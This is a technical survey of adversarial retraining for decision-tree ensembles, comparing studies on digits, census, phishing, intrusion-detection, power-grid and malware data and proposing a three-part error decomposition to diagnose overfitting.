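In each round, the fast L0 attack changed at most 28 pixels in each training image. It searched for the changes that minimized $yF(x)$, the current ensemble's score times the correct label. This meant looking for the most damaging example within the 28-pixel limit, not necessarily the nearest one. The limit was set at 28 because that is the length of the image's diagonal in pixels, and changing so few of the 784 pixels was judged unable to make a 2 look like a 6.

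Kantchelian and colleagues then trained the next tree on the original images plus the new adversarial ones, all correctly labeled. Each round replaced the previous round's adversarial images, so the training set never exceeded 24,000 images. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million adversarial images. To get an acceptable error rate, they had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6, which allows 64 leaves per tree instead of 16. The finished model was slightly more accurate on unaltered test images than the original.

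Under L0 attacks, the hardened model did better than the RBF support vector machine, which had been the hardest model to fool. But this score is less certain than the original trees' score. The exact solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine, so it was given the fast attack's solution as a starting point, and the score uses the best result it had after an hour. The hardened model's measured robustness is therefore an upper limit, as is the support vector machine's, and better attacks could reverse their order.

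Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, the hardened model was easier to fool than the original boosted trees. The one-hour limit doesn't weaken this finding, because a longer search could only have found smaller changes, which would make the hardened model look even worse.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests that adversarially boosted ensembles may stay fragile because of their first few trees. These trees are grown before there is much of an ensemble to attack, and they stay in the final model. Examples from later rounds influence only the later trees, whereas in a neural network every new example can affect the whole model.

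This can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier version of the Kantchelian paper used full retraining and still produced a model more fragile than the original under L1, L2 and L-infinity. It trained a model of 1,000 trees, attacked it with changes to at most 10 pixels, added the results to the data and trained a new model from scratch. It did this 60 times and kept all the examples, more than 700,000 in total, so every tree in the final model had adversarial examples in its training data from the start.

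The mismatch between norms seems a better explanation. An L0 attack makes large changes to a few pixels, so an ensemble can resist it by relying a little on each of many pixels. But an L-infinity attack can change every pixel slightly, so it has more thresholds to cross in that kind of ensemble. Neither version of the paper tests this directly.

Under L0, however, the full retraining worked. The median number of pixels an attacker had to change rose from 8 to 30, well beyond the 10 allowed in training. The model became more fragile in the first few rounds before it improved, so a study that retrained only once or twice on this task would have recorded a failure.

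The fully retrained models also tended to make fewer errors on unaltered test images. The earlier version therefore describes retraining as a form of regularisation, in which adversarial examples reduce overfitting to accidents of the training data instead of causing it. The evidence is thin, though, because the original model got only about five of the 1,990 test images wrong, so one or two fewer errors would count as an improvement.

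### A general scheme for retraining

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) turned the retraining loop into a general algorithm that works with any learning method and any attack. The algorithm attacks only the malicious training points, because only their owners want them misclassified. It keeps every adversarial example it finds and stops when a round produces no new ones, which must happen eventually if the features can take only finitely many values. In the paper's experiments, this took between 5 and 20 rounds.

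The stopping rule leads to a guarantee. Let $D$ be the original data, $N$ the added examples and $O(f,x)$ the attacker's changed version of a malicious input $x$ when facing model $f$. When the loop stops, the final model satisfies

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup N} L(f(x),y)\;\;\ge\sum_{\text{benign}} L(f(x),y)+\sum_{\text{malicious}} L\big(f(O(f,x)),y\big).$$

The left side is the ordinary training loss on the enlarged data, and the right side is the loss on the original data under attack. The full result also adds the same penalty on the model's parameters to both sides. The inequality holds because the last round produced no new changed inputs, so every changed input on the right is already in the enlarged data. The left side therefore includes all the loss terms on the right, plus others that cannot be negative. Lowering the ordinary loss on the enlarged data thus lowers an upper bound on the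 loss under attack.

The guarantee holds only if the attack used in training is the one the attacker will use, and a real attacker may have a better one. If the training attack is a search that can get stuck, Li and colleagues restart it from random points and prove a weaker bound that holds with high probability. The loop also has to keep the added examples at full weight, so removing some or reducing their weight to restore the class balance voids the guarantee.

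The inequality applies to trees too, but the loop may never stop on them. In the two-point problem with near misses, every round moves the threshold a little and produces a new adversarial example. Even if the loop stops, the inequality covers only the training points, so a forest of fully grown trees can reach almost zero loss on the enlarged data and still be easy to fool on held-out inputs.

Li and colleagues tested their retraining scheme on spam from the Enron email collection and on handwritten digits. On a version of the spam data with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did nearly as well as a method that directly minimises the loss under attack. That method can't handle many more than 30 features, while retraining ran on 2,000. After retraining, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers all kept high accuracy under attack and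 were never significantly worse on unaltered data.

Another training attack was modelled on people. In an earlier experiment, volunteers had edited ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. Retraining a support vector machine on simulated edits of this kind made it noticeably better at catching the emails the volunteers had edited. This suggests that the training attack doesn't have to match the real one exactly, although ten emails is a very small test.

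None of these experiments used trees. The scheme can be run on tree ensembles, but the good results came from models that respond quite differently to an added example. A linear model has one boundary, so moving it for one example also moves it for neighbouring inputs, whereas a deep tree can give the example a small box of its own.

### A smooth version of the worst case

Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, changed the loss instead of adding rows to the training data. Their method still does not use the gradient of the model with respect to its input, which is zero almost everywhere. Boosting needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score, and that gradient exists for trees too.

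The method works because the training data determine every threshold a tree could use. Suppose "hours worked per week" takes the values 20, 35, 40, 45 and 60 in the data. The software places thresholds only at those values, so 46 hours and 59 hours always lead to the same leaf. If a person who works 40 hours can claim up to 8 more, only three variants need to be considered: the true value, one between 40 and 45, and one above 45. Applying the same reasoning to every feature reduces infinitely many possible changes to a finite list, though the list can grow quickly when the attacker can alter many features.

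Adversarial training would take the highest loss on this list. The maximum is not differentiable everywhere, so Calzavara and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation called LogSumExp:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{z\in A(x_i)}e^{L(f(z),\,y_i)},$$

where $A(x_i)$ is the list of variants of training point $x_i$. If three variants have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, the expression gives 2.27, a little above the true maximum. When the next tree is fitted, the three variants get 11%, 13% and 76% of the point's weight. Training thus concentrates on the worst variant without ignoring the others. As the ensemble changes, the weights shift to whichever variant is worst at the time.

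A test of the method used census records of about 48,000 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker was a low earner trying to qualify for a loan. They could claim extra working hours or capital gains and misstate their occupation, education or marital status. High earners had no reason to lie, so the attack could create false positives but no additional false negatives. The table shows the results for the strongest attacker. Precision is the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners, recall is the share of real high earners the model finds, and F1 combines the two.

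| Training method | Precision (before → after attack) | Recall | F1 (before → after attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.763 → 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.693 → 0.630 |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.842 → 0.822 | 0.505 | 0.631 → 0.626 |
| LogSumExp training | 0.764 → 0.653 | 0.663 | 0.710 → 0.658 |

LogSumExp training had the best F1 score both with and without the attack. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that the attacks may act as a regulariser, and Kantchelian and colleagues make a similar suggestion in the earlier version of their paper.

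But the F1 scores don't show how little the new loss did to stop the attack itself. For every 1,000 real high earners, the precision and recall figures imply that ordinary boosting wrongly approved about 197 low earners before the attack and 381 after it. The number rose from 205 to 352 with LogSumExp training, but only from 95 to 109 with adversarial boosting. Adversarial boosting was therefore by far the most resistant of the three, but it missed almost half of the high earners.

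The paper attributes this caution to the class balance. Only low earners had adversarial versions, so adversarial boosting trained on many extra negative examples and learned to predict "low income" too often. LogSumExp training avoids this because all variants of a person share the weight of a single training point.

Adversarial boosting looks less effective when the measure doesn't depend on the model's cutoff between yes and no. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues reran it on three datasets in a second paper, *Treant* (2019), which mainly presents a new way of growing robust trees. They used ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. They searched exhaustively for the most damaging changes in both training and testing, so a weak training attack can't explain the results.

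Adversarial boosting scored worse under attack as the attacker's budget grew, even when the training budget matched it. Between the smallest and largest budgets, its score fell from 0.902 to 0.793 on census records, from 0.824 to 0.732 on wine quality and from 0.749 to 0.622 on credit card defaults. Calzavara and colleagues argue that adding examples minimises the average error over the original points and a sample of attacks, and that a low average doesn't rule out a bad worst case. Against the strongest attacker, models trained with small budgets did poorly, and results improved only as the training budget approached the attacker's.

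## What happens when retrained ensembles are attacked again

A retrained ensemble usually classifies the adversarial examples in its training data correctly, because it learned from them with the right labels. To find out whether it has become harder to fool, a tester has to run a new attack against it. The attack should start from held-out inputs and must work on a model whose output is flat almost everywhere.

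Testing a retrained model on old adversarial examples can be misleading. In the previous section's two-point problem, the retrained tree classifies the near miss correctly, so its measured accuracy on adversarial examples would rise from 0% to 100%. However, a new attack within the same budget still fools the tree.

A bad result from replaying old adversarial examples on a retrained model is more informative than a good one. If the model still gets many of them wrong, an attacker who can make the same changes can cause at least that many errors, and probably more.

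### Attacks that stall on flat outputs

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is an attack that needs no access to the inside of a model. It nudges one feature at a time by a small amount $h$ and estimates the slope of the loss from the result:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x + h\,e_j) - L(x)}{h},$$

where $e_j$ means that only feature $j$ changes. It then moves the input in the direction that seems to raise the loss.

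This estimate is often useless for a tree ensemble, whose output is flat between thresholds. Suppose an input has a value of 0.45 for some feature, the nearest threshold is at 0.50 and $h$ is 0.01. The estimated slope is exactly 0, although a change of just over 0.05 might flip the prediction.

Rajhans and Khawarev measured how much this matters. Their score is the average accuracy over all budgets up to 0.3,

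$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3} \text{Acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon ,$$

which they estimated from ten budgets. They ran three attacks on undefended models. Besides ZOO, they used Square Attack, the 150-query random search described earlier, and HopSkipJump, which sees only the predicted class. HopSkipJump finds a point on the decision boundary by repeated halving, then samples random directions there to decide where to go next.

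| Dataset | Model | Unaltered accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing addresses | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
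| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely reduced XGBoost's accuracy, while random search cut it by more than half. ZOO also made XGBoost look more robust than the forest on all four datasets, but under random search XGBoost was less robust on three of them.

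ZOO remained weaker than random search even when it searched more. On the phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of refinement steps from 20 to 200, and XGBoost's score stayed at 0.920 throughout. On UNSW-NB15, probing more of the features lowered the score from 0.964 to 0.852, but random search had lowered it to 0.299. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the gap between XGBoost's scores under the two attacks averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

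ZOO doesn't always fail on trees, though. Sirait and Triwinarko, in *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, attacked forests and XGBoost models that separate normal from malicious network traffic. When they told ZOO to turn malicious records into "normal" ones, it never succeeded. When they asked only for a change of class, and had put the features on a common scale, it succeeded on 80% of the records against XGBoost and 5% against the forest. (Another table in the manuscript implies 95% and 13.5% for what looks like the same setting, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

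They conclude that the second goal is easier. But with only two classes, the two goals are the same for a malicious record, so the difference probably comes from how the software runs the search. Scaling can't be the whole explanation either, because Rajhans and Khawarev also scaled their features and ZOO still failed on XGBoost. Anyone testing a retrained ensemble can safely conclude very little about the trees from a failed ZOO attack.

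A genetic attack, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate inputs, needs no slope. In the same experiments, it fooled XGBoost every time and the forest on 99.9% of records with scaled features. It never fooled a forest trained on unscaled features with each category as a separate yes-or-no column. However, the limit on each change was 0.1 in both cases, which is only a tenth of a byte for an unscaled byte count. Some of that forest's apparent strength may therefore come from the small limit.

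### Random search before and after retraining

Rajhans and Khawarev retrained both types of ensemble on two of their datasets: a balanced set of 10,000 web addresses with 48 features, and UNSW-NB15, with 82,332 records and 43 features. Each ensemble had 200 trees, with a depth limit of 12 for the forests and 6 for the XGBoost models. They retrained once, adding examples made with random search at the full budget of 0.3.

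The phishing XGBoost model improved most. Its score under random search rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its accuracy on unaltered addresses fell by only 0.001. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's score rose from 0.184 to 0.340, and XGBoost's rose by 0.075 from about 0.30. The phishing forest's score fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

The phishing XGBoost result is strong evidence that retraining can help trees a great deal. But an average over budgets can hide how much accuracy a model still loses at the larger ones. A model that starts at 96% accuracy, falls linearly to 0 at a budget of 0.1 and stays there would score 0.16, so the original forest's 0.184 on UNSW-NB15 is close to total collapse.

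After retraining, that forest classified 32% of test inputs correctly at a budget of 0.167, up from almost none. At 0.3, it classified only 7% correctly, even though the training examples had used the same budget and type of attack. The gain of 0.156 in the average mostly means that an attacker now needs a somewhat larger change.

The gains also carried over unevenly to other attacks. The UNSW-NB15 XGBoost model improved by 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, neither of which had supplied any training examples. The forest on the same data improved by 0.006 under ZOO and not at all under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump was already a weak attack on that forest, which left less room to improve, but a general gain in robustness should probably still have raised the score. On the phishing data, XGBoost's score under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, although it doubled under random search.

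Rajhans and Khawarev probably reran the attacks on the retrained models, though the paper never says so outright. It describes the retrained XGBoost model as one that ZOO can now fool slightly, and it gives new accuracy curves over the whole range of budgets, while the training examples came from only one budget. The poor result for the UNSW-NB15 forest at 0.3 also doesn't look like the result of a test on examples it had already learned.

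The smaller changes are harder to distinguish from noise. The random search and ZOO scores come from 300 test inputs, and the HopSkipJump scores come from 120. With 300 inputs, an accuracy near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025. The paper reports the spread across five seeds for its comparison of attacks on undefended models, but not for retraining.

The phishing forest's score before retraining is 0.793 in the main comparison but 0.769 in the retraining experiment. This difference of 0.024 is half the size of the loss attributed to retraining, so retraining may not have made the forest easier to fool. XGBoost's improvement of 0.383 is far too large to explain this way.

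The phishing result has a different weakness, because some of the gain may come from resisting impossible inputs. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the full budget can move it by at most 0.15, to a value that no real address has. Such a change would easily fool a tree with a threshold very close to 0 or 1, and training on the in-between values could push the threshold away. That would raise the score without making the detector any better against someone who edits real addresses. The paper acknowledges that its attacks can produce impossible records, but it doesn't test how much of the gain came from such threshold shifts.

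Two of these doubts don't apply to the retrained forest that Floris and colleagues tested on web requests, because it improved against fresh attacks that consisted of SQL requests. Together, the two studies make it hard to attribute every reported gain to replayed examples or impossible inputs.

### Networks and support vector machines on the same data

Rajhans and Khawarev also hardened a neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, on the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data. Adversarial examples made up 20% of the training mix and were generated with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at a budget of 0.05. FGSM calculates the gradient of the loss once, then moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The network's average accuracy under attack rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.12, and its accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by 2 to 4%.

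The network gained less than the phishing XGBoost model and about as much as the trees on UNSW-NB15, but these gains are not directly comparable. The network trained on changes one sixth as large as those used for the trees. It also faced gradient attacks, which use the model's internals, while the trees faced a short random search. Training with changes of a different size or attacking the trees more strongly could easily change the ranking.

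The models also lost different amounts of accuracy before retraining. On the phishing data, attacks had cut the network's accuracy from 0.857 to an average of 0.610, and adversarial training recovered between a third and a half of that loss. XGBoost had lost 0.609 and recovered 0.383, or nearly two thirds. On UNSW-NB15, however, the forest recovered a fifth of its loss and XGBoost about a ninth.

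The network's reported gain of 0.08 on UNSW-NB15 does not fit the paper's other figures. The undefended network scored 0.692 under FGSM and 0.774 on unaltered inputs. The gain would raise the first score to 0.772, and a 2 to 4% loss would lower the second to less than 0.76. The hardened network would then be more accurate under attack than on unaltered inputs. Presumably the gain on that dataset was smaller, or Rajhans and Khawarev measured it from another baseline.

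The network did better under attack on UNSW-NB15, even without the disputed gain. Undefended, it kept an average accuracy of 0.692, compared with 0.340 for the retrained forest and about 0.37 for the retrained XGBoost model. A stronger gradient attack, with ten larger steps, lowered the network's accuracy only to 0.674. But the trees were far more accurate on unaltered records, at over 95% compared with the network's 77%, so choosing between them means trading one kind of error for another. On the phishing data, the retrained XGBoost model reached 0.755, slightly above the 0.69 to 0.73 that the hardened network's gain implies if the gain refers to FGSM. That result favours trees, although the attack on them was probably weaker.

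Comparisons with support vector machines (SVMs) are harder to interpret. In the digits experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues, adversarially boosted trees did better than an SVM under L0 attacks, but nobody had hardened the SVM. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests a linear SVM, a logistic regression and a random forest on the same images, all without hardening. Its forest scores come from an attack that doesn't use any information about the trees.

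The study used gradient attacks directly on the two linear models, but tested the forest on adversarial images made for a separate logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the forest's accuracy at a budget of 0.01 was 40.31% with a single-step attack and 40.32% with a repeated one. No model in the study exceeded 41.06% on the unaltered photographs, so the forest lost less than a percentage point.

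This means that logistic regression and the forest have different weak spots, but the forest may still have many. On handwritten digits, an exact solver found changes of just 0.014 that fooled boosted trees.

The SVM's scores may be too high as well. On the digits data, at a budget of 0.02, the repeated attack left it with 55.60% accuracy and the single-step attack left it with 54.28%. A repeated attack should normally do at least as much harm, because it has more chances to find a damaging change. The study suggests that the repeated attack's small steps stall once they cross the decision boundary.

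### Detectors for a power grid

Some published figures for retrained trees come from tests that break the fair-test rule in several ways. One such result is often summarized as retraining gains of 6% for a random forest and 11% for a single tree. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites these figures as evidence that tree-based models benefit only slightly from retraining. For neural networks, it lists gains of about 4% in one intrusion detector and 10 to 15% in models for industrial sensor data.

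But elsewhere the review gives 6 and 11 percentage points as the damage done by the attack. The original study, *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2021), shows that the second reading is right. It reports gains from retraining of 11 points for the forest and 17 for the single tree. With these figures, the review's contrast between small gains for trees and larger ones for networks largely disappears, although the studies used different data and attacks and so were never directly comparable.

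Anthi and colleagues used measurements from a small test version of a power grid, with 128 features and records of both normal operation and attacks. The models were a random forest and J48, a program that grows single decision trees. They changed the malicious records with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which calculates how strongly each feature influences a neural network's output and changes the most influential features first. Trees don't supply the derivatives that JSMA needs, so the researchers ran the attack on a neural network and gave the resulting records to the trees.

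The tree models did poorly on the test set even before any attack. In cross-validation on the training data, the forest had an F1 score of 0.94 and J48 had 0.87. On the unaltered test set, the scores were 0.61 and 0.60, and each model missed over 40% of the malicious records. The study doesn't explain this drop. The most damaging version of JSMA lowered the forest's F1 to 0.55. At many other settings the forest's score rose, which means the attack made malicious records easier to detect.

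Each model was retrained after adding a random tenth of the altered records from its most damaging attack setting to the training data. The results are averages over ten runs with different samples. The forest improved at every other attack setting tested, while J48 improved significantly at only about 30% of them. The headline gains compare the best score at any setting before and after retraining, which rose from about 0.65 to 0.76 for the forest and from 0.63 to 0.80 for J48.

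The neural network supplied all the altered records, and nobody ran a new attack that searched for changes that would fool the retrained trees. The test inputs also weren't fully held out, because the records added to the training data were altered versions of malicious records from the test set. Anthi and colleagues left the exact setting they had trained on out of the test, but the other settings changed the same underlying records. Each retrained model had therefore already been trained on one version of about a tenth of the malicious records in its test.

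Retraining may also have done something other than repair the attack's damage, because the forest's best score under attack afterwards was well above the 0.61 that the original forest got with no attack. The test records may have differed from the training records, and retraining on some altered test records may have helped the forest handle that difference. A retrained model's score on the unaltered test set would help settle this, but the study gives only cross-validation scores.

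An earlier version of the study with the same title (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports damage of 16 and 20 points and gains from retraining of 2 and 11. It used a different test set and added 20% of the altered records instead of 10%. Because the forest's gain goes from 2 points to 11 when the set-up changes, these results are not a firm basis for saying how much retraining helps trees.

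### Botnet detectors

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) also used a replay in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, but theirs gave a bad result, which makes it more useful. They trained a separate forest to recognise traffic from each of six families of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that an attacker controls. The data contained millions of connections from a university network.

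The attack applied a fixed set of changes and did not search for the forests' weaknesses. It made malicious connections longer, or added bytes or packets to them, in nine steps from one extra second, byte or packet to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes or 100 packets. It changed up to four features at a time, in every combination, and updated any features that depend on them, such as bytes per second, which produced 810 altered datasets. An infected computer could plausibly make such changes by waiting a little or sending junk data, so the altered records are more realistic than those of most attacks on tabular data.

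Altering the traffic records cut the forests' average detection rate from 96.8% to 25.7%. Apruzzese and colleagues then added a tenth of the altered records to the training data and tested the retrained forests on the same 810 datasets. Detection rose to 49.9% on those datasets and stayed at about 97% on unaltered traffic.

Even in this generous test, the retrained forests missed half of the malicious connections. An attacker who searched for the best changes within the same limits would presumably evade detection more often. The forests must have learned more than the examples they were shown, because even if they detected all the altered records in their training data, they must also have detected about 44% of the rest, compared with 25.7% before retraining. But many of the remaining records were variants of the same connections, made by the same method, so this shows only that the trees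 generalised to similar records.

The study mainly proposed another defence, distillation, which uses no adversarial examples. A first forest labels each connection with the share of its trees that classify it as malicious, for example 0.69 instead of 1. A second forest learns to predict those shares, and an output above one half counts as a detection. The softer labels are meant to make the second forest less dependent on small differences in a few features.

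The distilled forests detected 51.5% of the altered connections, slightly more than the retrained forests, and 97.5% of the unaltered connections. They clearly beat the undefended forests on 759 of the 810 datasets. For the two largest steps, their detection rate was close to 50%, while the undefended forests' rate had fallen to about 15% or less.

Distillation used no adversarial examples, yet it did as well as retraining on the kind of changes used in the test. But the recipe for those changes was the same for every model, so no attack was tailored to the distilled forests. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had evaded distilled neural networks, but they consider that attacker unrealistic because it has complete control of the detector. Their test is reasonable for an attacker who can't query the detector and simply adds delays and junk data, but it doesn't show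 what would happen against one who can search for changes that evade detection.

### Scores before and after

The table lists the scores of the hardened models. The studies use different measures, so the sizes of the gains can be compared only within a study, and even there the network and the trees faced different attacks.

| Model and data | Measure | Training attack | Test attack | Before | After |
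|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing (Rajhans and Khawarev) | Average accuracy | Random search, budget 0.3 | Random search, apparently fresh | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Forest, phishing (same study) | Average accuracy | Random search, budget 0.3 | Random search, apparently fresh | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 (same study) | Average accuracy | Random search, budget 0.3 | Random search, apparently fresh | about 0.30 | about 0.37 |
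| Forest, UNSW-NB15 (same study) | Average accuracy | Random search, budget 0.3 | Random search, apparently fresh | 0.184 | 0.340 |
| Neural network, phishing (same study) | Average accuracy | FGSM, budget 0.05 | Gradient attack, budgets up to 0.3 | 0.610 under FGSM | 0.08 to 0.12 higher |
| Forest, power grid (Anthi and colleagues) | Best F1 at any setting | JSMA on a neural network | Other JSMA settings, same test records | about 0.65 | 0.76 |
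| J48 tree, power grid (same study) | Best F1 at any setting | JSMA on a neural network | Other JSMA settings, same test records | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Retrained forests, botnets (Apruzzese and colleagues) | Detection rate | Fixed increases | Replay of the same altered datasets | 0.257 | 0.499 |
| Distilled forests, botnets (same study) | Detection rate | None | Fixed increases, no search | 0.257 | 0.515 |

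## The overfitting explanation and how to test it

Retraining made some tree ensembles much harder to fool and left others about as fragile as before. The overfitting explanation is that the fragile ones learned the added examples but little about the space around them, so a new attack soon finds another nearby input they get wrong.

Researchers have offered parts of this explanation more often than they have tested it. Yang and colleagues describe trees, forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers as local predictors, whose output depends on labelled points close to the input. Citing earlier work, they add that adversarial training appears to be ineffective for such methods, and they propose a different defence. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) traces evasion to "blind spots", regions where a model's predictions are unreliable because it had too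 few training samples there. Neither passage reports a measurement of what a retrained forest has memorised.

Rajhans and Khawarev explain their best result in nearly the opposite way. They write that the phishing XGBoost model's score doubled because training on adversarial examples "forces a smoother partitioning" of the input space. Like the overfitting explanation, this is an interpretation of a score. Both explanations could be right about different models, so it helps to be precise about what memorising would look like in a tree.

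### How a tree can memorise an added example

The six-leaf tree for ten web addresses misclassified a phishing address as legitimate once the address was padded from 48 to 51 characters. If we add the padded address to the training data as phishing and grow the tree again, the threshold at 50 moves to 51.5, halfway between the added example and a legitimate address of 52 characters. The other thresholds stay where they were.

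The new tree classifies the added example correctly and resists every change of up to three characters to the original 48-character address. But it still labels everything from 51.5 to 58 characters legitimate, so a new 50-character phishing address needs only two characters of padding to be labeled legitimate. The 52-character legitimate address is also easier to misclassify now, because the threshold is half a character away instead of two.

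With more features, the corrected part can be a much smaller share of what the attacker can reach. If the new leaf covers half of the attacker's range on each of ten features, it covers $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of the possible changes by volume. Real leaves usually cover more. A tree stops splitting once a leaf is pure, so the leaf may have edges on only three of the ten features and cover 12.5% of the volume. Volume is only a rough guide to how easily the attack succeeds, because an attacker may search for changes that work instead of picking them at random.

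Depth makes this kind of box memorisation possible. A fully grown tree can keep splitting until the added example has its own leaf, whereas a shallow tree has to give it the same label as many other points. A forest still misclassifies a point next to the added example if most of its trees vote for the wrong label there.

Counting regions seems to support the explanation. Rajhans and Khawarev trained XGBoost models with 200 trees of up to 64 leaves each, so by the $L^T$ limit each model could have as many as $10^{361}$ regions. They added at most 2,500 adversarial examples to the phishing data.

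The comparison doesn't prove that the added examples corrected only a few regions. The number of regions is an upper limit, and only those within the attacker's budget matter. More importantly, regions share leaves. One added example can change a leaf in each of the 200 trees, and each of those leaves belongs to an enormous number of regions, so the example may correct far more than the region it falls in.

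### Three different failures

A new attack on a retrained ensemble can succeed for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The ensemble may resist changes to the inputs it trained on but not to new inputs, as with the 50-character phishing address. It may resist the particular change in its training data but not another change to the same input, as when a threshold moves to 0.53 and the attacker uses 0.54 instead. Or the attacker may use a different norm or a different kind of attack, which is why adversarial boosting with L0 changes failed under L-infinity.

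Failure on new inputs is ordinary overfitting, and failure on new changes is overfitting to the attack. Failure under another norm or attack is harder to call overfitting, because the training data never included changes of that kind.

A malware experiment shows how large that last failure can be. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest to recognise malicious Windows programs. They attacked it with AIMED, which edits the program file and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works. They retrained the forest on examples made from 1,500 malicious programs, using either AIMED or one of three attacks that change the features directly and need less computation.

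| Source of added examples | Accuracy on unaltered files (%) | Accuracy under AIMED (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| Gradient attack on a neural network | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| Genetic search that obeys feature rules | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| Genetic search without rules | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| AIMED | 91.20 | 95.24 |

Raising the number of added examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no noticeable difference for the three attacks that take less compute. The same forest improved by 19 points with the same number of examples from AIMED, so forests can learn from adversarial examples when they come from the right attack.

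The attacks that needed less computation had moved the inputs to different places than AIMED had. By the paper's measure of size, AIMED's changes averaged 42.26 and the others' about 0.02. The directions also had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39, where 1 would mean the same direction. Both genetic searches changed only features that count byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed features that describe which system functions a program imports.

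Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion, but for this forest the kind of example clearly mattered more than the number. In another of their experiments, a neural network for botnet traffic was trained on a simple gradient attack and then completely resisted a realistic one. Both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one port.

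Training on the right kind of change can carry over well to new inputs. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* trained four tree-based models on just one adversarial version of each malicious connection. The models then detected most variations of the attacks, and three of the four scored over 97% in the test with several attack classes. This is evidence that the models didn't memorise individual inputs. They may still have memorised the attack, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the adversarial test records targeted the retrained models or the original ones.

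### Three error rates

Three measurements on the same retrained model can separate overfitting to the attack from overfitting to the inputs:

- $B$ is the share of the added adversarial examples that the model misclassifies.
- $D$ is the share of the original training inputs that it misclassifies already or that a fresh attack makes it misclassify.
- $E$ is the share of held-out inputs for which the same is true, with the same attack and budget.

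The robust test error then splits into three parts:

$$E = B + (D-B) + (E-D).$$

$B$ measures what the model failed to learn even from the examples it was given. $D-B$ measures overfitting to the attack, and $E-D$ measures overfitting to the inputs.

In a hypothetical example, a forest trains on 1,000 inputs and one adversarial example made from each. It misclassifies 20 of the added examples, so $B$ is 2%. A fresh attack succeeds on 380 of the 1,000 training inputs, so $D$ is 38%, and on 450 of 1,000 held-out inputs, so $E$ is 45%. The gap $D-B$ is therefore 36 percentage points, and $E-D$ is 7.

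This forest has mostly overfitted to the attack. Training on more inputs of the same kind, each with one adversarial example, might close the 7-point gap but leave the larger one. It would be better to start by adding several different changes to each input, or by running more rounds of attack and retraining. If $B$ had been 40%, the diagnosis would be underfitting, and shallower trees would probably make it worse.

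$E$ alone doesn't show whether retraining helped, so a study also needs the original model's error under an equally strong attack. Part of $E-D$ may also be ordinary overfitting, unrelated to the attack. If the invented forest gets every unaltered training input right and 4% of unaltered held-out inputs wrong, ordinary overfitting could account for most of the 7 points.

The fresh attack should also try the old adversarial examples, because otherwise a poor search could make $D$ lower than $B$. Even a decent search can miss many successful attacks. On breast cancer data, Andriushchenko and Hein used a random search to measure the robust test error of an adversarially trained ensemble and got 19.7%, while the exact solver gave 27.0%.

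A large $D-B$ could come from tiny boxes around the added examples, or from a training attack that stops just past each threshold, so that the model never trains on the worst changes. Measuring how far the new adversarial examples lie from the old ones would help distinguish these causes, because memorised boxes should leave many new adversarial examples very close to the old ones.

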